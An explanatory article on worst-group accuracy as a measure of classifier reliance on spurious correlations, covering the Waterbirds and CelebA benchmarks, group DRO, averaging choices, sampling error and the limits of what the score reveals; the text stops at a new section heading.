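# Worst-group accuracy as a measure of robustness to spurious correlations, scored on whole images and on image regions

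## Spurious correlations and the image tests used to study them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its worst-group accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly in the group of test pictures where that share is lowest. Researchers use this score mainly to judge whether a classifier depends on a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link in the data between a class and a feature that does not make a picture belong to that class. A common example is that most photographs of cows show them on grass. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes how a model may learn to detect the grass and then do badly on a picture of a cow on a beach.

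### What a classifier learns under standard training

The classifiers are neural networks, which use a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers to turn the pixels of a picture into a score for each class. To set those numbers, the training program runs labelled pictures through the network and computes the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. It then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the average loss over all the training pictures, and repeats the process many times. This standard training method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

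Average loss does not depend on why a prediction is correct. If nearly every waterbird in the training set has water behind it, a network that responds to the water classifies nearly all of those pictures correctly, and its average loss falls about as much as if it had responded to the bird. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are core features, which determine the class. The water is a spurious attribute, a feature that tends to appear with the class but does not determine it, and a model that bases its predictions on it has learned a shortcut.

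Which feature a network relies on depends on more than correlation. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), networks rely on the spurious attribute when it is also relatively easy to learn. Networks tend to learn the simpler of two patterns even when both predict the label equally well, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A feature may be easier to learn partly because it takes up more of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a study that used drawn circles and squares of varying size, offers the number of pixels a feature covers as a possible reason why networks favour backgrounds over the smaller objects in front of them.

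The training set usually contains some exceptions, such as a few cows on beaches. These raise the loss of a model that relies on grass, but they are too few to affect the average much. A large network can also memorise them, meaning that it fits those particular pictures using patterns that do not carry over to new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires the least memorising. When the spurious attribute fits most of the data, and fits it more cleanly than the core feature does, that solution is to use the attribute for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. They offer this as an intuition, supported by simulations and an analysis of a simple linear model. If it is right, a network can label every training picture correctly,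 including the exceptions, and still depend on the spurious attribute.

Definitions of a spurious feature vary. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) require it to be correlated with the class but not causally related to it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses a more visual definition, in which core attributes are always part of the object and spurious ones only tend to occur beside it. The survey by Ye and colleagues formally defines the attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which presumably means that it does not determine the label, since it does predict the label in the training data. All three definitions cover water behind a bird. They fit less well when the label describes a person's hair and the attribute is the person's gender, which is not an object beside the hair. In such cases the attribute is spurious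 because of how the task is defined, here with a label that is supposed to describe only hair.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset with a spurious correlation whose strength they controlled. They cut each bird out of its photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using the pixel-level outlines supplied with the collection, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a separate collection of photographs.

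The two classes are waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other birds are landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Qiu and colleagues point out that a rule using only the background would therefore label about 95% of these images correctly.

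Crossing the two classes with the two backgrounds gives four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the conflicting groups, where the spurious attribute points to the wrong class. Both are small in the training set, and waterbirds on land, the smaller, has only 56 pictures. For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues dropped the 95% rule and divided each class equally between the two backgrounds, which they could do only because they were making the pictures themselves. A test set with the training proportions would have held too few conflicting pictures for a reliable estimate.

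### CelebA

CelebA contains some 200,000 portraits of celebrities, with nothing pasted into them. The class is hair colour, blond or not blond. The spurious attribute is gender, recorded as the presence or absence of the label "Male". The four groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Women make up about 94% of the blond faces in the training set, a figure that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) and many other papers repeat. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the full counts for both tests.

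| Dataset | Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
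| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, each background indicates a different class. In CelebA, only one gender clearly indicates a class, since about 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, but neither are about 76% of the women. A rule based on gender alone would therefore answer "not blond" for every face and be right for about 85% of the training set, the same as a rule that ignored the image. Gender can still lower a network's training error, but only in combination with the hair. For instance, it can help decide doubtful cases, because lightish hair is less likely to be labelled "blond" on a man than on a woman. Blond men are thus the only conflicting group in the strict sense. Women without blond hair are the largest group rather than exceptions, even though women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set.

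Both tests remain in regular use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses them with the training counts above. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also uses both, but its version of Waterbirds has 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. That is twelve fewer landbirds and twelve more waterbirds than in the counts above, with the same total. The difference is small, but it shows that papers that name the same test may not use exactly the same labels.

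### Where in the picture a cue sits

Some spurious attributes, such as the water behind a bird, cover most of the image. Others occupy a small patch or have no location. These differences matter a good deal for any score computed on parts of images.

Some spurious cues are confined to one object in the image. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), which introduced accuracy scores for image regions, gives the example of animal pictures in which butterflies mostly appear with flowers. The flower could be painted out without changing the butterfly. Medical images contain many such cues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) names the drain as a typical shortcut for that diagnosis. Boland and colleagues explain that a network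 that detects the drain will be less accurate on patients who have not yet been treated. A local cue can also be much smaller. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) used a line three pixels long in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other.

The same paper also tested the opposite kind of cue, a random noise pattern that covers the whole picture, differs for each class, and is barely visible to people. The paper used this noise to represent effects such as slight distortions in a camera lens. Overall brightness is a more familiar example. If the pictures of one class happen to be darker, darkness is correlated with that class, but the cue isn't confined to any one part of the picture, so smaller pieces of the picture are dark too.

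A background falls somewhere between the flower and the brightness, and the literature disagrees on how to classify it. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) class the pasture behind a cow and ambient lighting as global shortcuts, and contrast both with watermarks and logos. Varma and colleagues use "global" only for signals that do not belong to any particular region, such as brightness and gender, and say they did not design their method for such features. It seems best to treat the background as a separate category. It has a location, everything outside the bird, which the outlines used to make Waterbirds record to the pixel. But it is not an object, and it borders the core feature along the bird's whole edge.

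The gender cue in CelebA is hard to locate in the image, although it has been described as global. A network might pick up gender from the lips, the jaw, the length of the hair or some mixture of these. Lipstick, for example, covers only a small region, and Sagawa and colleagues treat the dataset's label for wearing it as related to gender. The group labels record only whether the face is a man's or a woman's, so they don't identify which features a network uses.

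### Boxes, embeddings and matching pictures to text

Scoring part of an image requires marking that part off, usually with a bounding box. This is an upright rectangle around one object, which a dataset stores as a few coordinates, often with a label such as "flower". A box is quicker to draw than an outline but less precise. A box around a gull with spread wings also takes in a fair amount of sea, so it includes the background cue, whereas a box around a butterfly may well leave out the flower. People can draw the boxes by hand, or a program that proposes likely objects can supply them. Another option is to divide the image into quarters, as Varma and colleagues did for their tests on small images of digits and clothing.

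The region scores also depend on vision-language models. Many networks turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Training places inputs with similar content close together in this space. A vision-language model has one network that turns pictures into embeddings and another that turns text into embeddings in the same space. Developers train the model on pictures paired with captions, so that each picture ends up near its own caption and away from the others. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs, is the best-known example.

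A model like this can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without a classifier trained for the purpose. One writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a butterfly" and "a photo of a beetle", computes the embedding of each text, and assigns the picture to the class whose text embedding is closest to the picture's. The same comparison can label a single bounding box, given an embedding of its contents, and region scores depend on this step.

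Vision-language models can also learn shortcuts. Developers often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as chest X-rays with doctors' reports. If butterflies and flowers often appear together in that collection, the embedding of a flower may move closer to that of the text "butterfly". Varma and colleagues expect such a model to make mistakes on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers, which are again the conflicting groups. Researchers also test vision-language models on the two older tests, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses both, with the same four groups in each.

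Suppose two models both label a picture of a gull over the ocean "waterbird", one because of the gull and the other because of the ocean. Their labels may well match on every picture in which bird and background agree, which is about 95% of the Waterbirds training set. The models might give different labels to a woodpecker pasted onto a lake. But each model still outputs a single label for the whole picture, with no record of the pixels that led to it, so a score computed from these labels gives at most indirect evidence of which part of the image a model depends on.

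## How average and worst-group accuracy are calculated on whole images

### Groups and the lowest accuracy among them

Calculating worst-group accuracy requires a class label *y* and a spurious-attribute label *a* for every test picture. A group *g* = (*y*, *a*) contains all the test pictures with that pair of labels. The model receives only the picture, and the evaluator uses the attribute labels afterwards to sort the model's answers into groups.

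If a group has *n* test pictures and the model classifies *c* of them correctly, the accuracy in that group is

A(g) = c(g) / n(g)

and worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these values:

worst-group accuracy = min over all g of A(g)

Some papers, including Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper on overparameterisation, instead report the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate in any group, or 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. The survey by Ye and colleagues uses the highest loss in any group. Loss also depends on how confident the model is, so a few very confident mistakes can give one group the highest loss while another has the highest error rate.

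Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that the model could have on any mixture of these groups. The average accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when every image comes from the worst group. This holds only if the images within each group stay of the same kind. If waterbirds on land start to appear in deserts instead of forests, the accuracy measured for that group may no longer apply.

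The groups can overlap. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also uses a collection of online comments with 16 groups, formed from eight identities and two classes, and a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups. The minimum accuracy over these groups still makes sense, but an average weighted by group size would count some comments twice.

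### Three averages

Average accuracy is a weighted sum of the group accuracies,

average accuracy = Σ w(g) × A(g), where the weights w(g) add up to 1

and papers use at least three sets of weights. One option is to weight each group by its share of the test pictures, which is the same as counting the correct answers over the whole test set. Another is to use the shares in the training set, which estimates how the model would do on new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training data. A third is to give every group the same weight.

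On Waterbirds the three can differ widely, because the group proportions in the training and test sets are so different. The accuracies in this example are invented, but the group shares come from the real group counts.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of test set | Share of training set | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 38.9% | 73.0% | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 80% | 38.9% | 3.8% | 25% |
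| Waterbird on land | 65% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 11.1% | 22.0% | 25% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **87.4%** | **97.0%** | **84.8%** |
| **Average minus worst group** | | **22.4 points** | **32.0 points** | **19.8 points** |

Weighting each group's accuracy by its test count gives an average of (2,255 × 99 + 2,255 × 80 + 642 × 65 + 642 × 95) / 5,794, or 87.4%. Weighting by the training counts gives (3,498 × 99 + 184 × 80 + 56 × 65 + 1,057 × 95) / 4,795, or 97.0%. Worst-group accuracy is 65% in every case, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy for the same model ranges from about 20 to 32 points, depending on the weights.

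The rule that uses only the background is a more extreme case. It misclassifies every picture in the conflicting groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Its average accuracy is 95% with the training weights but 50% with either of the other two weightings.

The weights can change which of two models has the higher average. Suppose a second invented model is right 93% of the time in every group. With the training weights, its average is four points lower than that of the model in the table (93 against 97), which would suggest that equal accuracy across groups comes with a lower average. With the test weights, its average is more than five points higher than the other model's.

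In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, because they had deliberately made the test set more balanced. Later papers seem not to do this consistently. For a network under standard training, Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports 91.5% and 74.9%, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 90.8% and 73.2%. The newer averages probably use test-set shares, since it would otherwise be odd for the average to fall by about six points while worst-group accuracy rises by about ten. The gap between the two measures shrinks from 33 points to about 17, and a good part of that change probably comes from the weighting.

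Le and colleagues call a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy a strong indicator that a model relies on a spurious correlation. The next section examines whether it is. Readers can't compare two such drops without knowing which average each one uses.

On CelebA, the first two averages are almost the same because the official test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. Blond men make up 0.9% of both sets, so accuracy on them barely affects either average. If a model's accuracy on that group rose from 40% to 90%, its average over the test set would rise by less than half a point, while an average that weights the groups equally would rise by 12.5 points.

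A training-weighted average leaves out any group that has no examples in the training set. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, in which some groups appear only at test time. Le and colleagues include a medical case, a collection of skin photographs in which nearly half of the harmless growths have coloured patches stuck to the skin beside them and none of the cancerous ones do. They created the missing group for the test by adding patches to pictures of cancers. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 86.9% on this test but only 34.4% in the worst group.

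### Training on the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues reported the lowest group accuracy and also trained networks to improve it, using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Earlier researchers had applied group DRO to other problems, such as data from several sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to groups defined by a class and a spurious attribute. Later papers, including that of Le and colleagues, cite their work when calling worst-group accuracy the standard measure.

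Standard training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises each group's weight in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and then adjusts the network more strongly for pictures from heavily weighted groups. This method requires a group label for every training picture.

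The first attempt mostly failed. Once a large network has memorised the exceptions in the training set, its loss is close to zero in every group, so the average and worst-group losses are both near their minimum and group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. One was a much stronger L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the squares of the network's adjustable numbers. The other was early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the training set instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives the worst-group accuracies on the test sets.

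| Training setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the network fits the training set | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings found in a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

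Under the usual settings, group DRO performed about as well as standard training on CelebA but was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, though Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Once the networks could no longer fit all the training images, standard training gave up accuracy on the rare groups, which group DRO could not do. It did so even on the training images, because the rare groups hardly affect the average.

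Part of the improvement to 91.4% came from a correction for group size. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues added a term *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the number of training pictures in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. The term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight. This correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

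They also tried a simpler remedy, drawing training pictures from every group equally often. This amounts to minimising the equally weighted average of the group losses. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, well above standard training and a little below group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so accuracy can still differ between groups that are weighted equally.

In the wider search, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figures use the training weights. In Luo and colleagues' table, where the average for standard training appears to use the test weights, group DRO has the higher average on Waterbirds, 92.0% against 90.8%. It still has the lower average on CelebA, 93.9% against 95.5%, where the choice between those weights hardly matters. The often-mentioned drop in average accuracy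 may therefore be partly due to the choice of weights, at least on Waterbirds.

Network size, as well as the training objective, can affect the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In their paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing size, giving the rare groups extra weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

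### Scores in recent papers

Papers from 2026 still report a wide range of worst-group accuracies. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, Waterbirds scores run from 73.2% for standard training to 92.9% for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a trained network on data with equal numbers from each group. On CelebA, standard training scores 44.6% and group DRO 88.9%. The lowest score, 24.4%, is for a method meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations, but whose settings were chosen without group labels. Their own method, SAGE, generates extra training images and uses no group labels at any stage. It reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

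*Mind the Tail* (2026) reports lower scores on Waterbirds for models trained on a subset of the data. A random subset gave 52.3%, one with more pictures from the conflicting groups gave 63.7%, and the paper's own selection method scored higher still. The difficulty of the pictures also mattered. With the number of pictures from each group held fixed, choosing difficult ones gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

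The best of these scores are hardly above the original paper's 91.4% and 88.9%. Much of the later work has tried to reach the same level with fewer group labels. The scores for standard training vary more, and on Waterbirds alone they range from 6.7% to 74.9% in the papers mentioned so far, depending on training length, the penalty and other settings. An improvement "over standard training" therefore means little unless the paper also reports its own standard model's score.

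### Related scores

Three other scores resemble worst-group accuracy, and papers sometimes use them side by side.

*Minority-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group with the fewest training pictures. Le and colleagues explain that the training data determine which group this is, whereas the worst group depends on the model. The two are usually the same under standard training, where blond men are the rarest group and also have the lowest accuracy. They can differ once a method has raised accuracy on the rarest group, and minority-group accuracy is then higher than worst-group accuracy. Le and colleagues report a group DRO model with 88.7% accuracy on blond men and a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, for women without blond hair. Their own method, PruSC, removes about half of a network's connections. Its accuracy on blond men was 91.2%, the highest of the four groups, and its worst group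 was blond women at 89.6%.

*Accuracy on the conflicting groups* pools those groups into one. In the invented Waterbirds example, the model correctly classifies 80% of landbirds on water and 65% of waterbirds on land. The pooled accuracy again depends on the weights: it is 72.5% with equal weights and 76.7% with the test counts. Both values are higher than the worst-group accuracy of 65%. In the official version of CelebA, where blond men are the only conflicting group, the score is the same as minority-group accuracy.

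*Unbiased accuracy* is the accuracy on a test set in which class and attribute are unrelated. Le and colleagues define the unbiased accuracy gap as the accuracy on the official test set minus the unbiased accuracy. A small gap is meant to show that the model treats the groups alike. This interpretation can fail on Waterbirds, because each class in the official test set is already split evenly between the two backgrounds. If that set serves as the balanced one, the gap is zero for every model, including the rule that uses only the background. If the unbiased accuracy is instead the equally weighted average over groups, the invented example has a gap of 2.6 points (87.4 minus 84.8), which reflects only the different numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

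Even on CelebA, the gap can be small while accuracy in one group is low, because high accuracy in other groups offsets it. Le and colleagues tested the same hair-colour model for several attributes. With gender as the attribute, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 48.5% and an unbiased accuracy gap of 7.0 points. With heavy make-up as the attribute, the gap was only 0.9 points, but worst-group accuracy was 79.0%, about ten points below the model's average.

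*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reports both worst-group and unbiased accuracy. It adds robust coverage, a single number that summarizes the trade-off between average accuracy and either of these two measures.

### Sampling error in a small group

A group accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of pictures. If a model would be right on a share *p* of all possible pictures of some kind, and the test set contains *n* of them drawn independently, the observed accuracy varies around *p* with a standard error of

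√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.2 points in the smallest Waterbirds test groups, which have 642 pictures each, and 2.2 points in the CelebA group of blond men, which has 180. In the largest CelebA group, with 9,767 pictures, it is only 0.3 points. The observed accuracy would be within about two standard errors of the true one in 95% of cases, so it could easily be anywhere from 88% to 92% in the smallest Waterbirds groups and from 86% to 94% for blond men in CelebA. Classifying one more picture of a blond man correctly raises that group's accuracy by 0.6 points.

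Sagawa and colleagues printed these standard errors beside their best results. For group DRO they reported 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA, which match the formula for 642 and 180 pictures. Group DRO's advantage over standard training, 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, is far larger than these errors. Its advantage over drawing equally from every group is less certain. On CelebA that advantage was 5.6 points, and its standard error would be about 3.6 if the two models' errors were independent. They are not independent, because both models classified the same 180 men and probably failed on many of the same pictures. Comparing the models picture by picture would be more precise, but it requires their individual answers, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

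In many papers, the figure after the ± sign is the variation between repeated training runs, which comes from chance during training. Luo and colleagues, for example, report 85.7 ± 0.3% for their method on CelebA, from three runs. The ± 0.3 leaves out sampling error, the variation that would come from using a different sample of test pictures, because all the runs use the same ones. If blond men were the worst group in those runs, the sampling error would be 2.6 points, nearly nine times as large.

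Rarer combinations make the problem worse. When Le and colleagues used beards as the attribute, their test set had just 64 pictures of blond people with beards. Standard training correctly classified 24 of these (37.5%), group DRO 55 (85.9%) and PruSC 59 (92.2%). Standard training clearly did badly here, but the ranking of the other two depends on only four pictures.

### Why the lowest of several estimates is too low

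Taking the minimum over groups tends to make worst-group accuracy too low. Each group's observed accuracy may be too high or too low, but it is correct on average. The minimum tends to select a group whose observed accuracy came out low by chance. The lowest observed accuracy can never exceed the observed accuracy of the truly worst group, which is correct on average, so the lowest observed accuracy is on average too low or, at best, correct.

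Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% in every group and the test set has 100 pictures per group. With four groups, its measured worst-group accuracy will be about 87% on average. With 16 groups it will be about 84%, even though the model is no worse. *HSFM* (2026), for example, uses a version of CelebA with four groups of 100 test pictures. On the official test sets of Waterbirds and CelebA, the 90% model's measured worst-group accuracy would be about 89% on average, only about one point too low.

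The size of the bias also depends on the model. When accuracy on one group is far below the rest, as it is for blond men under standard training, that group scores lowest in almost every sample and the bias disappears. The bias is largest when the model is about equally accurate on all groups, which is what group DRO and similar methods are designed to achieve. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the performance of the methods that come closest to this goal. The effect is too small to matter when comparing them with standard training, but it can matter when comparing two good methods whose scores differ by a point.

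Researchers on fairness have described the same mechanism for other summaries of group results. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the difference in performance between groups exaggerate it because they ignore the uncertainty of each group's figure. According to the slides of *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), the amount of bias can also depend on how the groups are formed, so such measures do not allow a fair comparison between different ways of forming them. The slides give a simple correction for the variance between groups, which is to subtract the average of the squared standard errors. There is no equally simple correction for the minimum. An evaluator could use half of the test pictures to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. This removes the effect of bad luck, but the result is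 too high if the wrong group is chosen, and splitting a group of 180 leaves only 90 pictures for each step, which makes both less precise.

### Choosing a model by its validation score

Researchers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings and lengths of training, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures, called a validation set. The chosen version's score on that set tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to a version that had good luck. For example, 20 versions might each have a true accuracy of 90% in a worst group of 133 pictures, the size of the smallest validation groups in Waterbirds. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score between 94% and 95%. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller. Measuring the chosen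 version on a separate test set removes this inflation, leaving only the downward bias from taking the lowest group accuracy, described above.

A test set can't correct a bad choice of settings made on the validation set. *Mind the GAP* lists 133 validation pictures for each of the two waterbird groups, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set like the test set. They warned that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a validation set as uneven as the training data. The version of Waterbirds in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* has such a validation set, with 898 landbirds on land and only 13 waterbirds on land. Each picture in the smallest group therefore changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. If two models have true accuracies of 80% and 90% on waterbirds on land and their errors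 are independent, the worse model will score higher on 13 pictures about 15% of the time, and the two will tie another 17% of the time.

Group labels in the validation set also provide information, even when the training program never sees a group label. Luo and colleagues list the worst-group accuracy of two older methods on CelebA with and without these validation labels. JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the pictures that a first model got wrong, reaches 81.1% with them and 40.6% without. LfF, which gives extra weight to pictures that are hard for a biased model, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. Much of these methods' worst-group accuracy on CelebA thus seems to depend on using group labels to choose the right version of the model.

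Waterbirds gives a further advantage to methods that train on its validation set, because bird type and background are unrelated in that set. Le and colleagues tested a form of deep feature reweighting that balances the classes but not the groups. When they retrained the last layer on training images, worst-group accuracy was 75.5%. They cite an earlier result of 92.6% for the same approach with validation images.

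## What a high or low worst-group accuracy shows about a model

Sampling error aside, a model's accuracy on any one of the named groups, or any mixture of them, is at least its worst-group accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the same point in terms of loss in *Change is Hard*. A hospital can use this minimum even if it doesn't know how many of its patients with a collapsed lung will already have a chest drain, or why the model makes its mistakes.

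Most papers also infer why a model makes mistakes. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn to search the web when they should run code, says explicitly that the highest group risk and its gap to the average risk "quantify this reliance" on the spurious attribute. This inference has three premises.

- A model that relies on a spurious attribute is less accurate where the attribute misleads.
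- The group labels record that attribute.
- Nothing else makes the worst group hard to classify.

A high worst-group accuracy shows that a model does not rely on the spurious attribute only if relying on it would lower accuracy and the labels are correct. A low score is evidence of reliance only if nothing else explains it.

### Reliance that costs little accuracy

A toy model shows how reliance can leave the score almost untouched. Let the core feature *c* and the spurious attribute *s* each be +1 or −1, and let the correct class be the sign of *c*. The model computes

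2*c* + *s* + noise

and predicts the sign of the result. The noise stands for everything that varies from picture to picture, such as blur or an odd pose, and follows a normal distribution with mean zero. When *c* and *s* agree, the sum without noise is 3 or −3, and *s* supplies a third of it. When they conflict, the sum is only 1 or −1, so a smaller amount of noise is enough to reverse the answer. The table compares this model with one that ignores *s* and uses 2*c* + noise.

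| Standard deviation of the noise | Uses *s*, attribute agrees | Uses *s*, attribute conflicts | Ignores *s*, every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

With little noise, the model that uses *s* has nearly perfect worst-group accuracy, even though it gives *s* the same weight as in the bottom row. A worst-group accuracy of 97.7% can therefore come from a model that uses *s* on fairly clear pictures or from one that ignores *s* on noisier ones. Standard training tends to produce models that use *s* because using it raises average accuracy. In the bottom row, if *s* agrees with *c* in 95% of the training pictures, average accuracy is 99.1% with *s* and 97.7% without it.

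If future pictures resemble the test pictures, reliance that never changes an answer does no harm, and it is reasonable for worst-group accuracy to count only the harmful part. But if the pictures become noisier, and the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 1, accuracy in the conflicting groups falls to 84.1% for the model that uses *s* and only to 97.7% for the other. The test on clear pictures would not have revealed this difference.

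There is some evidence that real networks with high worst-group accuracy still rely partly on spurious features. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a test that alters a picture to change a bird classifier's output, then measures how much the output of a separate background classifier changes with it. In an example from Waterbirds, the relative change was 0.35 for a baseline network that relied on the background and 0.25 for one trained with group DRO. The average over 4,097 test pictures was also lower with group DRO. Group DRO reduced the link to the background but did not remove it.

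Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derived a formula for worst-group error that has the same structure as the toy model. In simplified notation, and for the usual case in which the conflicting groups are the worst, it is

worst-group error = Φ(½*S* − ½*C*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The core term *C* is the distance that the classifier's score moves, on average, when the class changes and the attribute stays the same. The spurious term *S* is the distance it moves when the attribute changes and the class stays the same. Both distances are in units of the score's standard deviation within a group. In the toy model with a noise of 1, *C* is 4 and *S* is 2, so the error is Φ(−1), or 15.9%.

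The derivation needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the classifier is linear and that the embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance (spread and shape) in all groups. Changing the class is assumed to shift the average embedding by the same amount for either attribute value, and vice versa. The derivation also assumes that the two classes are equally common, that the two attribute values are equally common, and that the conflicting groups are almost absent from the training set. Park and colleagues defend the shared covariance with earlier findings about deep networks. They concede that the near-absence of conflicting groups is a strong assumption, but point out that other theoretical work makes it too.

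Even if all this holds, worst-group error depends only on the difference between *C* and *S*. An accuracy of 84.1% could mean *C* = 4 and *S* = 2, as in the toy model, or *C* = 2 and *S* = 0. In the second case, the model ignores the attribute but is not very good at recognising the class. Training can therefore raise worst-group accuracy by increasing *C* without changing *S*, the model's reliance on the attribute. Park and colleagues' method rewards a large *C* and penalises a large *S*.

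The other groups' accuracies help distinguish the two cases. Under the same assumptions, accuracy where the attribute agrees with the class is Φ(½*C* + ½*S*), which is 99.9% for the model that relies on the attribute and 84.1% for the one that doesn't. A gap between groups is therefore better evidence of reliance than a low worst-group accuracy. But when every group's accuracy is close to 100%, the gap is too small to measure, whatever the value of *S*.

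A fall in worst-group accuracy after an edit meant to reduce reliance on a spurious feature does not show that reliance has increased, because reducing reliance can also lower the score. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports on networks edited to respond less to a spurious feature, by adjustable amounts. As the reduction grew, worst-group accuracy rose and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to a different group becoming the worst one, because the network still depended more on the feature for that group. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors or outdoors, the best setting left a gap of only 0.1 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

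### Attributes that the labels miss or misstate

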